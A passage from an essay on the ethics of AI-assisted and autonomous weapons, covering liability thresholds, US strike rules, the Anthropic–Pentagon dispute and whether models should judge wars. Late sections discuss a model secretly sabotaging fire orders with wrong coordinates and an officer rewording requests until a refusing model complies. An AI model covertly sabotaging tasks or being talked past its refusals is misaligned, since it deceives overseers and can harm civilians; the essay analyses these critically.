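A developer could require a dated record of the acts that show a combat role for each person or group on a list, and have the system return "must not attack" if the record contains only a score or a designation. Officers could still write false records, but they would have to invent specific acts, which investigators could later check. A developer could also limit the system to uniformed forces in wars between states, where the category is hardest to broaden. B could use such a system against A's army, but it would be of little use to a state fighting an armed group without uniforms.

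## How would an individual-liability rule be written into a system?

A drone that applies the status rule perfectly may still kill A's conscript cook, because the rule does not depend on what he has done. To make the drone spare soldiers who are not liable, B's engineers would have to add McMahan's conditions to the specification. Sensors reveal much less about these conditions than about status.

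| Condition | Evidence that could exist | What nobody can observe from above a battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| The person's side lacks a just cause | Who crossed the border first, diplomatic records, leaders' statements | Why the two armies are fighting |
| The person contributes to the unjust threat | Unit, job, weapon, recent firing | Whether the job matters to the war, or whether the soldier is secretly sabotaging it |
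| The person is responsible for contributing | Age, conscription law, enlistment papers, private messages | What the soldier believes, what he could have found out, who threatened him |
| Killing is necessary | Exits, distances, positions of friendly troops | What he would do if spared, and how soon his army would replace him |
| Killing is proportionate | The lives at risk, and all the evidence of responsibility | How much risk B should accept in order to spare him |

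The first entry is the same for every soldier in A's army, so someone can fill it in once for the whole war. If it is wrong, nothing the drone detects will correct it.

Contribution is easier to observe for some soldiers than for others. Lazar separates "micro-threats" to particular people from the "macro-threat" that a state poses as a whole. When A's sentry aims at one of B's infantrymen, he poses a micro-threat that a camera can detect. The cook contributes only to the macro-threat. B would need a model of how A's army works to estimate his share, which would probably be too small to measure.

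Responsibility is the hardest condition. A liability rule can treat soldiers as individuals only where B has evidence about individuals, and most of the evidence B could get is general, such as A's conscription law or the lies on A's television. On that evidence, every conscript is equally likely to be responsible. If B has nothing else, the system will permit attacks on everyone who wears the same uniform and does the same job, or on none of them, which makes it in effect a status rule.

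The engineers also have to decide what the system should assume when an entry is blank, as most will be. If it assumes that soldiers are responsible unless the evidence shows otherwise, B can fight much as the law already allows. The opposite assumption would ground most of B's drones.

### A worked example

Suppose B's drone finds a man in what looks like A's uniform. The system puts the chance that he is a combatant at 0.95 and the chance that A's cause is unjust at 0.7. A is the aggressor in this example, but an honest system would have only evidence of that. If he is a combatant and A's cause is unjust, the chance that he is responsible enough to be liable is 0.6. The chance that he is liable is then:

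P(liable) = 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.40

If B simply declares A's cause unjust, the second figure becomes 1 and the result rises to 0.57, although B has learned nothing new about the man. If A did the same, its drones would compute 0.57 for B's sentry, who is defending his country.

Each probability in the calculation has to assume that the earlier conditions are met, because the questions are connected. If an invasion is obviously unjust, for example, its soldiers have less excuse for joining it. The calculation also follows the combined rule, so it leaves out the chance that the man is a liable civilian. Finally, it assumes that he contributes enough and that killing him is necessary and proportionate. If the chance that killing him is necessary were 0.8, the result would fall from 0.40 to 0.32.

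The system also needs to know how high the chance must be before it may fire. Let the moral cost of wrongly sparing a liable person be 1, and the cost of wrongly killing someone who is not liable be *k*. If *p* is the chance that the man is liable, firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*k*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p*. Firing is the better choice only if (1 − *p*)*k* is less than *p*, which means:

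*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

If wrongly killing a person is nine times as bad as wrongly sparing one, the system may fire only when the probability that the person is liable is above 0.9. At exactly 0.9, it would kill one person who was not liable for every nine who were.

| *k* | May fire above | Honest estimate (0.40) | A declared unjust (0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | May attack | May attack |
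| 1 | 0.50 | Must not attack | May attack |
| 9 | 0.90 | Must not attack | Must not attack |
| 99 | 0.99 | Must not attack | Must not attack |

With *k* at 9, the system will not fire on anyone in A's army while the chance that A's cause is unjust stands at 0.7, because the product can never exceed its smallest factor. Better cameras would not change this. Even if B declares A unjust, the chance that the man is responsible has to reach about 0.95. The rule would therefore leave B close to pacifism even during an invasion by A.

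B can avoid this result in three ways, each of which makes killing easier to justify on paper. It can lower *k*, but at the honest estimate *k* would have to fall below about 0.66, which would treat killing an innocent person as less bad than sparing a liable one. It can count very slight responsibility as enough for liability. Or it can declare A unjust. If B does both of the last two, and the chance of responsibility rises to 0.95, the result is just over 0.90 and the drones may fire on nearly every soldier they find. A few program settings therefore determine which side of Lazar's responsibility dilemma B faces, near-pacifism or killing with too few limits.

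The 0.7 also differs from the other figures because an error about the war makes every strike wrong at once, whereas errors about individual men tend to even out over many strikes. Suppose B's drones kill 100 men, each with an honest estimate of 0.40 that he is liable. On average, about 60 of them would not be liable, but the actual number would be about 43 if A's cause is unjust and 100 if it is just.

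### How philosophers weigh the risk of killing the wrong person

According to Lazar, revisionists usually hold that incomplete information does not change what soldiers ought to do, though it may excuse them for failing to do it. That view is little help to an engineer, who has to specify what the system does with the information it has. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar calls this the question of subjective permissibility. If firefighters start a controlled burn and the wind changes, the burn was objectively wrong, but it may still have been subjectively permissible because nothing beforehand suggested that the wind would change.

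One approach permits killing only when a person's liability is beyond reasonable doubt, the standard used in criminal trials. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, argues that this approach faces insurmountable obstacles and that decision theory, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability, is more promising. *Duty and Doubt*, also by Lazar, raises a problem for rules that ignore any possibility below a fixed probability. Suppose a system ignores everything less likely than 1 per cent, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a figure on a roof is a civilian. If its designers split "civilian" into enough categories, such as roofer, aerial fitter and birdwatcher, the probability of each falls below 1 per cent and the system ignores them all. The formula above avoids this problem because dividing a possibility into parts does not change the total.

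The legal scholar Adil Haque (2012) objects to this kind of weighing in *Killing in the Fog of War*, which discusses how sure soldiers must be that a target is a combatant and not a civilian. He says that leading states and scholars let the required certainty vary with military and humanitarian considerations, and argues that this would sometimes permit soldiers to kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. Suppose a man may be a bomber about to kill four people. If every death counts equally, *k* is one quarter and the threshold is 0.2, so soldiers could shoot him even if he were nearly 80 per cent likely to be harmless.

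Haque would therefore require soldiers, at a minimum, to reasonably believe that someone is a combatant before intentionally killing that person. How much more certainty they need depends on the harm that mistakes would cause and on the difference between killing people and letting them die. For a planned strike on someone who poses no immediate threat, they nearly always need conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant.

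Lazar would include the difference between killing and letting die in *k*. If killing an innocent person is ten times as bad as failing to save one, *k* in the bomber case becomes 2.5 and the threshold rises to 0.71. Lazar weighs the two differently partly because of what we can know. Someone in the world will die in the next five minutes, and you could perhaps save them with a phone call, but you have no duty to because you cannot know whom to ring. But if you kill someone by accident, you have breached a duty to that person even if you could not have known. This supports a high *k* for a system that often cannot tell who is liable.

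With a high *k*, the two approaches would give the same result for most strikes but differ when the stakes are very large. If the suspected bomber threatens forty people, the threshold falls back to 0.2 even with the tenfold weighting, while Haque's minimum does not change. An engineer who finds a threshold of 0.2 unacceptable has a good reason to add a minimum to the formula.

*k* may not be a constant either. Lazar argues that a killing is more seriously wrong the more likely it was that the victim was not liable, because taking a bigger risk shows the person less respect. A system that used this idea would apply a higher *k* to targets whose liability is doubtful than to those whose liability is clear.

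*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) proposes replacing Haque's standard of reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, which requires that the target is more likely than not to be a combatant. This standard is easier to program, since software has scores but arguably no beliefs. If it were applied to liability, though, the threshold of 0.5 would fall between 0.40 and 0.57, so whether the man lived would depend entirely on whether B had declared A unjust. The paper also argues that the difference between killing and letting die deserves little weight when soldiers owe special duties to one another. B's drone has no such duties, so this argument applies only when the drone is protecting B's soldiers.

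Haque's other requirement, which concerns risk, is well suited to machines. Soldiers must accept whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty, or else hold their fire. They must also take further precautions, unless doing so would increase the risk to themselves substantially more than it would reduce the risk to civilians. A drone with nobody aboard can fly lower or circle for another hour at no risk to its operators, so firing without checking the target again would rarely be justified.

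Lazar notes that artificial agents could apply such criteria more readily than people can, because they process more information and do not panic. But artificial intelligence is already built on decision theory, and Lazar warns that future AI agents will all be consequentialists unless someone develops a version of decision theory that respects rights. A consequentialist targeting system could kill one innocent person whenever it expected to save slightly more than one.

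### Rules that need no verdict on the war

The justice of the war is the least reliable input, and B could choose a narrower rule that leaves it out. Under a present-threat rule, the system permits an attack only on someone who is threatening another person now. It could attack a gun crew shelling a town or a sentry who raises his rifle at an approaching patrol, but it would have to spare both cooks and both engineers. Most of the evidence is visible, and the rule gives A's and B's drones the same instructions, much like Rosen's proposal to target people according to their responsibility for a threat.

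The drawback is that B's sentry loses the protection that McMahan's theory gives him, because he threatens A's invaders when he defends his depot. B must also give up many attacks that would help it win. It could not bomb a tank battalion asleep in its camp the night before an assault, though it could attack the same battalion the next morning, when B's soldiers would be in far more danger.

A second rule would require capture whenever it is feasible. To apply it, the system would need the positions of B's troops and a limit on the risk they should take. B could easily evade this rule by sending only drones, because drones cannot arrest anyone and capture would never be feasible. The rule would therefore have to apply when B plans the operation, before it decides what to send.

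The human-rights standard combines the two. Police may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life, and they must try to arrest people first. McMahan and Walzer, who disagree about most things in the ethics of war, both think fighting terrorism is largely police work. Rosen, who quotes both, thinks they reach this conclusion too quickly. An air strike on Islamic State fighters who are battling Kurdish forces looks like war, and so does a strike on a weapons depot five miles away. A strike on a private house thirty miles away looks less like war, but it is hard to say what moral difference the extra twenty-five miles make.

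Chiesa and Greenawalt argue in *Beyond War* that the law of war's rules on killing should apply more strictly when an attack targets a single individual, regardless of distance. Their example is the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011. The proposal is awkward to apply to targeting software, because a program that scores people one at a time might be said to target single individuals even when it works through a whole army. The stricter rules would then apply on ordinary battlefields.

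### The American rules of 2013

The United States has tried an individual standard in practice. In May 2013, President Obama approved rules for strikes on suspected terrorists outside "areas of active hostilities", which in 2016 included Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The White House's *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force* told the public that a strike required:

1. a legal basis for using lethal force against the target;
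2. a "continuing, imminent threat" to US persons from the target;
3. "near certainty" that the target was present;
4. "near certainty" that no non-combatants would be injured or killed;
5. an assessment that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable alternative existed.

Officials could not use lethal force as punishment or as a substitute for a trial. This was a kind of combined rule, because a person had to be a lawful target and also meet an individual test. But the test concerned threat rather than responsibility, so a bomb-maker whose family was being held hostage could meet it as easily as a volunteer.

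The fuller text, the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), describes how officials applied the test. To nominate someone to be killed, an agency wrote a profile of the person that included any gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. The agency's lawyers reviewed the nomination, and the National Counterterrorism Center wrote an assessment. Senior officials from several departments then discussed the case. If the heads of those departments disagreed, the president decided. The agency had to report on a strike within 48 hours.

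The rules required near certainty that officials had found the right man, but officials only had to "conclude with confidence" that he posed the required threat. The published text gives no figure for either phrase. If officials were 80 per cent sure of the threat and 95 per cent sure that the drone had found him, the chance that the strike would kill someone who met the test would be 76 per cent. The rules also allowed a threat to count as "imminent" for twelve months, because officials reviewed each name on the list once a year unless someone proposed removing it sooner.

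The number of non-combatants killed in US counterterrorism strikes is disputed. ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, with 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths and 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths. Non-governmental organizations' estimates of non-combatant deaths ranged from just over 200 to just over 900. If the official total of deaths is about right, non-combatants were 2 to 5 per cent of the dead by the government's count and about a third by the highest outside estimate. These figures cannot show whether the 2013 rules worked, because more than half of the period came before them. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) lists 53 strikes in a year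 when the rules applied throughout. Rosen, who worked in Obama's White House, mentions estimates that strikes outside the war zones killed no civilians that year.

She questions such figures, citing a *New York Times* investigation which found that American strike cells had classified civilians as combatants on flimsy intelligence and had described strikes as self-defence to avoid strict rules. The unit it describes was fighting Islamic State, mainly in Syria, where the 2013 rules did not apply. The investigation is therefore better evidence of how soldiers can evade strict rules than of how often they broke the 2013 ones. If an autonomous system had an exception for self-defence, its operators could evade its rules in the same way.

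The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) applied the threat test to terrorist groups instead of individuals. Officials no longer had to show that a particular member threatened anyone, but removing him still had to serve the effort against the group. The new rules still required "near certainty" that non-combatants would be safe. According to Rosen, however, this reportedly covered only women and children, with a lower standard of "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* also points out that the reported rules only implicitly required that a person be a terrorist target.

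President Biden restored the individual test in October 2022. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, the president normally approved each target by name, and each had to pose a continuing, imminent threat. President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 30 January 2025 and brought back the 2017 rules, which have been the framework since then, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025) reported that commanders also gained more freedom to order air strikes without case-by-case approval from Washington.

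So within eight years, the test of individual threat disappeared, returned and disappeared again, without a vote in Congress. In a targeting system, the same change could be made by editing one line in a settings file. B will have to make that line hard to edit if it wants its liability rule to survive a change of government or military setbacks.

### What the system has to know about people

The 2013 rules belong to a wider change in how states justify killing. Issacharoff and Pildes (2013) argue in *Targeted Warfare* that armies once needed to know only that a soldier belonged to the other side, which a uniform usually showed. The US government was instead making "quasi-adjudicative" judgements about what particular people had done when it fought enemies without uniforms and away from active battlefields. The two authors expected armed forces to develop something like internal courts for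 these judgements, and real courts to review more of them.

A court also lets a person contest the case against him. In 2004, the US Supreme Court held that an American citizen detained as an enemy combatant could challenge the facts behind his detention. A man on a target list usually does not know he is on it, and nobody argues his side. A developer could require a separate team or program to look for evidence that he is not liable, but that team or program would be working from files his enemy had collected.

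These files need constant surveillance. ODNI says that officials judged who was a combatant from video, informants, intercepted communications, satellite and aerial imagery, local officials and public reports, gathered before, during and after a strike. Officials did all this for 53 strikes in 2016. No committee could discuss profiles as fast as US forces struck Iran in 2026. Software could write the profiles that fast, but it would then also be producing the evidence that officials were supposed to check.

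Judging liability requires even more private information than the American test did, because a person's reasons and beliefs matter. To learn that A's cook enlisted under threat of prison, B might have to read his messages or his family's. This gives B a humane-sounding reason to spy on millions of people, and if the files were stolen, A's police could use them to find reluctant soldiers.

Detailed files can also lead a state to kill people for what they did in the past. After recent killings of Hamas members, Just Security reports, the head of Israel's armed forces promised to "hold accountable everyone who took part in the October 7th massacre". Such killings target individuals who may well be responsible for terrible crimes. But on McMahan's theory, past guilt makes a person liable to be killed only if killing him would help avert a continuing threat, and the 2013 American rules prohibited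 killing as punishment. A specification would therefore have to treat the record of past acts as evidence about a present threat, and return "must not attack" if there was no other evidence.

Even if B had complete access to A's networks, its system would protect unwilling soldiers unevenly. A conscript who complained about the war in messages to his sister might survive because B's software had read them. Another might be just as unwilling but keep quiet because he knew his own government was reading his messages. B would have no evidence that he was coerced, so the system would treat him as willing.

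## Who should judge whether the war is just?

B's surveillance files describe A's soldiers one at a time, but under a full liability rule, a soldier's liability also depends on the chance that A's cause is unjust. That estimate could come from the state that deploys the system, an international body, the company that builds the model, or the model itself.

### The state that deploys the system

B's government knows things about the war that no outsider does, including intelligence it cannot publish. If B is a democracy, voters can also remove leaders who start a bad war. But governments almost never declare their own wars unjust, so a declaration that a war is just carries very little information. If half the wars a state might fight are just, and its government calls all of them just, a war it calls just still has only a 50 per cent chance of being so.

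A parliamentary vote would at least force a government to argue its case in public. But it would help little in A, where members of parliament hear the same false account of the war as the soldiers do. If they approved the war, A's drones would still treat B's sentry as liable.

Governments may prefer a narrower promise to use AI only lawfully. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues argue in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* that when a government judges its own compliance and other countries mostly stay silent, the line between lawful and unlawful becomes "entirely elastic". Their example is the attack on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, which they consider illegal aggression. At the time, the US government was demanding AI models for "any lawful use".

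Even an honest promise of lawful use would not protect B's sentry, because A's officers could fight an illegal war and still obey the law of war in every strike.

### An international court

McMahan has proposed an impartial international court that would rule on *jus ad bellum*. Soldiers would have a ruling on their war from a source other than their own government, so they would find it harder to plead ignorance if they fought on the wrong side. The court could also supply the missing number to targeting systems.

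No existing body can reliably judge whether a war is just. The UN Security Council can declare that a state has committed aggression, but any of its five permanent members can veto the declaration, and Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes that states have agreed to let it decide. Ukraine brought a case under the Genocide Convention, and within three weeks of the invasion the court ordered Russia to suspend its operations, but Russia kept fighting. In 2024 the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the claim that the invasion violated the convention. The International Criminal Court can try leaders for aggression, but generally not the leaders of states outside its treaty unless the Security Council refers the case.

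These bodies also rule on whether a war is legal, but McMahan's theory requires a judgment about whether it is just. An invasion to stop a massacre might be just even without Security Council authorization.

A new court could be wrong or biased, and its errors would mainly harm states that obeyed it. If it wrongly ruled against B, B's drones would stop flying, but A's would continue because A's engineers would never have connected them to the court's rulings.

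Delay is also a problem because the drones need an instruction for the weeks before the court rules. If they must hold fire, A may conquer B before the judges meet. If they may fire, many of the deaths will come before the verdict. The court could presume at first that an army fighting on its own territory is in the right. It is easy to check where an army is fighting, and the presumption gives the correct answer for A and B. But it would have favoured the Khmer Rouge when Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978 and ended their mass killings.

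A court's rulings would probably do more good if weapons suppliers followed them. A state can ignore a ruling or delete it from its own software, but it cannot make a foreign company deliver the next shipment of drones.

### The company that builds the model

A supplier can refuse A before any of A's officers has the software. But a company usually lacks secret intelligence, and nobody elected its managers. Its revenue also depends on the answer, so a company that wants A's contract has a motive to believe A's government. If the company wrongly condemns B, B loses a supplier in the middle of an invasion.

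Nossel (2026), in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, thinks that competition and commercial opportunity tend to defeat good intentions. One of her examples is Google, which pledged not to do evil and was later found to be secretly trying to accommodate Chinese censors. Refusal may also achieve little. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues point out in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that the military may replace a company that declines with one that accepts. Google, for instance, dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance in 2025. If only one company refuses, A loses some time and perhaps some quality but can still invade.

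### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought publicly over who may limit military use of the company's language model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use. The Department of War (2026) made this demand general policy in a memorandum of 9 January. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

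Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In a public statement on 26 February, it objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. It accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said today's models were not reliable enough to power them and would put American troops and civilians at risk.

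The Pentagon's stated position on these two uses was close to Anthropic's. Its spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The two sides disagreed largely about who had the right to set the limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which he formally did on 3 March.

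Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

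The courts also viewed the company's power over the model differently. The district court found that the two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down once the military has it. The appeals court emphasized what Anthropic builds in beforehand, noting that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. It also said that a dispute over an operation abroad had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". According to the district court, that dispute began with one executive's comment to another supplier, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection.

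Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

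Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic asked for a test of whether a particular war is just. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose, in any war the president chose to fight. Anthropic wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said it had never objected to a particular operation. The closest thing to case-by-case control in the court record is a Pentagon official's account of a December 2025 meeting, where he said Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. That call would have been about how the military used the model, not why it was fighting.

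Neither Anthropic's contract terms nor the Pentagon's depend on whether a war is just. Some Democratic leaders in Congress consider the attack on Iran illegal, and Nossel reports that Anthropic's legal complaint mentions the military's reliance on Claude in that attack. If A had bought Claude on Anthropic's terms, its officers could have used the model to plan the invasion of B, as long as people chose the targets. On the Pentagon's terms, A could also have put the model in its drones, and B's cook would be a lawful target under both contracts.

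Anthropic judges some of its customers by their ties to governments. It says that it stopped firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude, and that AI should help democracies defeat "autocratic adversaries". A company can judge a government before any war begins, but this is a poor substitute for judging the war itself, because democracies sometimes fight unjust wars and autocracies are sometimes invaded.

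Contracts are also a weak way to enforce any verdict on a war. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. According to the reported wording, quoted by Dorsey and colleagues, OpenAI's model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon could loosen this limit by changing its policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* describes a presidential order, NSPM-11, that requires the secretary to update the main policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. It also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the government's AI policies. A company that began to judge whether wars are just would risk losing its government business.

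### What soldiers may refuse

Soldiers already have a duty to refuse some orders. If an officer in A orders a soldier to shoot prisoners, the soldier must disobey, and a court will not accept the order as an excuse, because it was manifestly unlawful. But a soldier who thinks the whole invasion is unlawful has no generally recognized right to refuse to fight in it.

Selective conscientious objectors refuse to fight in one war but are willing to fight in others. As early as 1539, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria wrote that subjects must not fight in a war that seems patently unjust to them, even if their prince orders it. Most countries that excuse conscientious objectors excuse only those who reject all war. The US Supreme Court took this position in *Gillette v. United States* in 1971, in a decision that also covered Louis Negre, a Catholic who objected to the Vietnam War as unjust.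 Governments fear that they could not defend the country if conscripts chose their wars. Tom Dannenbaum, a legal scholar, would let soldiers refuse to take part in an illegal war and would have other countries treat those who do so as refugees.

One reason to treat the two refusals differently is that a soldier can more easily verify the grounds for one than for the other. Anyone can see that a prisoner's hands are tied, but a private in A cannot easily check whether B's army really crossed the border first. The same reason applies to machines. A drone's cameras can show that a man has surrendered, so a system can refuse manifestly unlawful attacks, as the status rule already requires, without judging whether the war is just.

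Many people think it is wrong to force someone to kill against their conscience, even if they have misjudged the war. This argument for allowing conscientious objection is weaker for drones, which can be built without a conscience. The case for letting machines refuse must therefore rest mainly on protecting the people they would otherwise kill. Whether the machine judges the war correctly then matters much more than it does for a human objector.

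### Should the model itself judge?

A language model has some advantages over a frightened conscript. It can compare thousands of documents, and no government can imprison it. But it may have no independent source of information about the war. The district court found that a deployed Claude model is static and that changing it means training a replacement. If A invades B after training ends, a model on A's closed military network has only the information about the invasion that A's officers give it. They can give it their government's version or tell it that the war is an exercise.

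The model's judgment also depends partly on its developer, because engineers choose the training examples that affect what it classifies as aggression. A developer could deliberately train the model to favour the developer's own country, or do so by accident if most of the news in the training data came from there.

If an army's drones all run the same model, a single error can stop all of them from fighting. Suppose that B has 1,000 soldiers, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of judging a just war correctly. About 200 of them refuse, and B fights on with the rest. Now suppose that B instead has 1,000 drones running copies of one model, which judges just wars correctly 95 per cent of the time. The drones do better on average, with 50 expected refusals. But if every copy reaches the same verdict, all 1,000 drones refuse to fight in one just war out of twenty. Real soldiers' judgments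 are not independent either, because they watch the same broadcasts, but they rarely all reach the same conclusion at the same time.

Copies that disagree with one another would create a different weakness, because an officer could keep asking until one agreed. Suppose the model rejects 90 per cent of requests to help with A's invasion, and its answer to each wording is independent of the others. An officer who tries twenty wordings has about an 88 per cent chance of having at least one accepted, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

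Democratic authority is another reason against models that judge wars. If B's parliament votes to defend the country, a company's engineers should not be able to overrule it through a model's training. Civilian control of the armed forces similarly depends on officers not deciding which wars to fight. Commanders also need to know what their equipment will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, complains of the "operational uncertainty" when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over lawful military uses. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one judge at the appeal hearing in May worried that the model was still "unpredictable". A model whose judgment of the war might change halfway through would be less predictable than one with two fixed restrictions.

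A vote in A's parliament may bind A's citizens, but it gives A no authority over the life of B's cook, who had no part in it. The democratic argument explains why A's engineers should not decide A's policy on their own, but it does not make the invasion permissible.

There is also a good reason to keep some power to refuse. An invasion has always needed the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom might desert, resign or leak the plans. Simpson and Müller worry that a government could replace unwilling soldiers with machines. If the machines obey every order, even to fire on the government's own citizens, that check disappears. People who build the systems can still object. Nossel reports that Anthropic employees voiced alarm after learning that the US military had used Claude in its raid to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. But once a model is running on a government's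 own computers, its makers' objections may have no effect.

These considerations support a narrow power of refusal. A model could refuse manifestly unlawful acts, such as drafting an order to kill prisoners, in any war and for either side. Vitoria's standard suggests extending this to patently unjust wars, such as when a request explicitly asks for a plan to conquer a peaceful neighbour. Few governments would write such a request, so the extension would stop few invasions, but it would also cause few mistaken refusals.

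How a model refuses matters as much as when it refuses. Suppose a model in A's headquarters judges the invasion unjust. If it openly declines to draft a fire order, commanders know what has happened and an officer can write the order by hand. But if it pretends to help and supplies the wrong coordinates, it secretly takes a military decision away from people, and the shells may land on a school. McMahan counts a human saboteur in an unjust army as a just combatant. Training models to imitate that saboteur would be dangerous, because a copy in B's headquarters that had been deceived about the war would sabotage B's defence in the same way.

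Microsoft has proposed a rule that fits this distinction. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of 14 September 2026 is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

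A model that followed this code could stop work on A's fire order if a rule prohibited the task, but it could not secretly sabotage the order. The ranking would also prevent it from resisting a shutdown on the grounds that B was in the right. But the ranking does not determine which humans should have control, so if A's government runs the model and writes its rules, a perfectly obedient model will help A invade.

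### At each target, or earlier?

Someone could judge the war when a company sells the system, when an army deploys it, or each time it considers a target.

| Time of the verdict | What people can know about the war | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Supply, perhaps years before a war | The buyer's government and its record, but not the cause of a future war | An aggressor gets the system, or a future victim does not |
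| Deployment, when a war begins or its aims change | Who attacked, what each side demands, the diplomatic record | Every system fights or stays grounded until someone reviews the verdict |
| Each target | Usually nothing more than at deployment | Attacks go ahead or stop in the middle of the fighting, with no time for an appeal |

The third option has few advantages. Judging again at every target whether the war is just gives officers more chances to manipulate the judgement and adds no evidence. The drone can instead apply a verdict that people reached earlier and use its sensors to gather facts about the person targeted.

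A verdict that grounded all of A's drones would also stop A from using them for a just rescue, such as preventing B's soldiers from massacring civilians in A. People could authorize such a rescue as a separate mission with its own area and time limit. The verdict on B may also change. If B drives out the invaders and then goes on to annex one of A's provinces, it no longer has the cause that justified its war. A verdict should therefore expire after a short period, such as a month, unless named officials renew it and record their reasons. Yearly reviews, like those in the American rules of 2013, would be far too infrequent when a war's aims can change in a week.

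For a government that wants an honest answer, the best time to judge the war is at deployment, because the main facts are available and the decision can still affect the whole campaign. B could ask a panel outside the military command to judge, and publish as much of the panel's reasoning as secrecy allows. This would not restrain A, whose government would appoint a panel that agreed with it. Only a decision that A does not control, such as a supplier's refusal, could restrain it.

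A supplier could keep some control after the sale by issuing licences that expire, so that A would have to request a renewal once the war had begun. But B would have to request one too, perhaps with A's army outside its capital, and the supplier could refuse out of error or fear. Any state that expected to be in B's position would have good reason to buy a system without such a licence.

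## How could a model be trained to follow one rule and not the other?

A supplier that has decided whether to care about the justice of A's invasion still has to train its model to act on that decision. A large language model's pretraining data probably includes the Geneva Conventions and a good deal of Walzer and McMahan, and the model can explain either theory. When an officer in A asks it for a fire order against B's field kitchen, its answer depends largely on how its developer trained it after pretraining.

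Developers have three main options. They can put a fixed filter outside the model to block forbidden outputs, as Arkin's ethical governor does for a robot. They can train the model on cases that people have labelled "may attack" or "must not attack". Or they can write down principles and the reasons for them, and train the model on that document and on text that applies it.

| Route | What the status rule needs | What the liability rule needs |
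|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter | Coded legal categories and reliable facts about the person | A verdict on the war and an estimate of each person's responsibility |
| Labelled cases | Cases that lawyers can decide from treaties and rulings | Cases with known motives and threats, and labellers who share one theory |
| Written principles | The treaties, with reasons for treating both sides alike | One theory of liability, a threshold for responsibility and a policy for missing facts |

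### A filter outside the model

A filter suits the status rule partly because its designers can leave out facts the rule doesn't use, such as who started the war. If the filter has no field for that fact, its output cannot depend on it. It is harder to keep that information from a trained model, since the place names in a fire order may reveal which army is the invader. A liability filter needs that field and many others that would usually be blank.

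Filters also work best when a system's output is narrow, such as a target list. A filter could check the coordinates in a drafted fire order against a list of hospitals, but a calculation of a bomber's fuel would contain no target coordinates to check.

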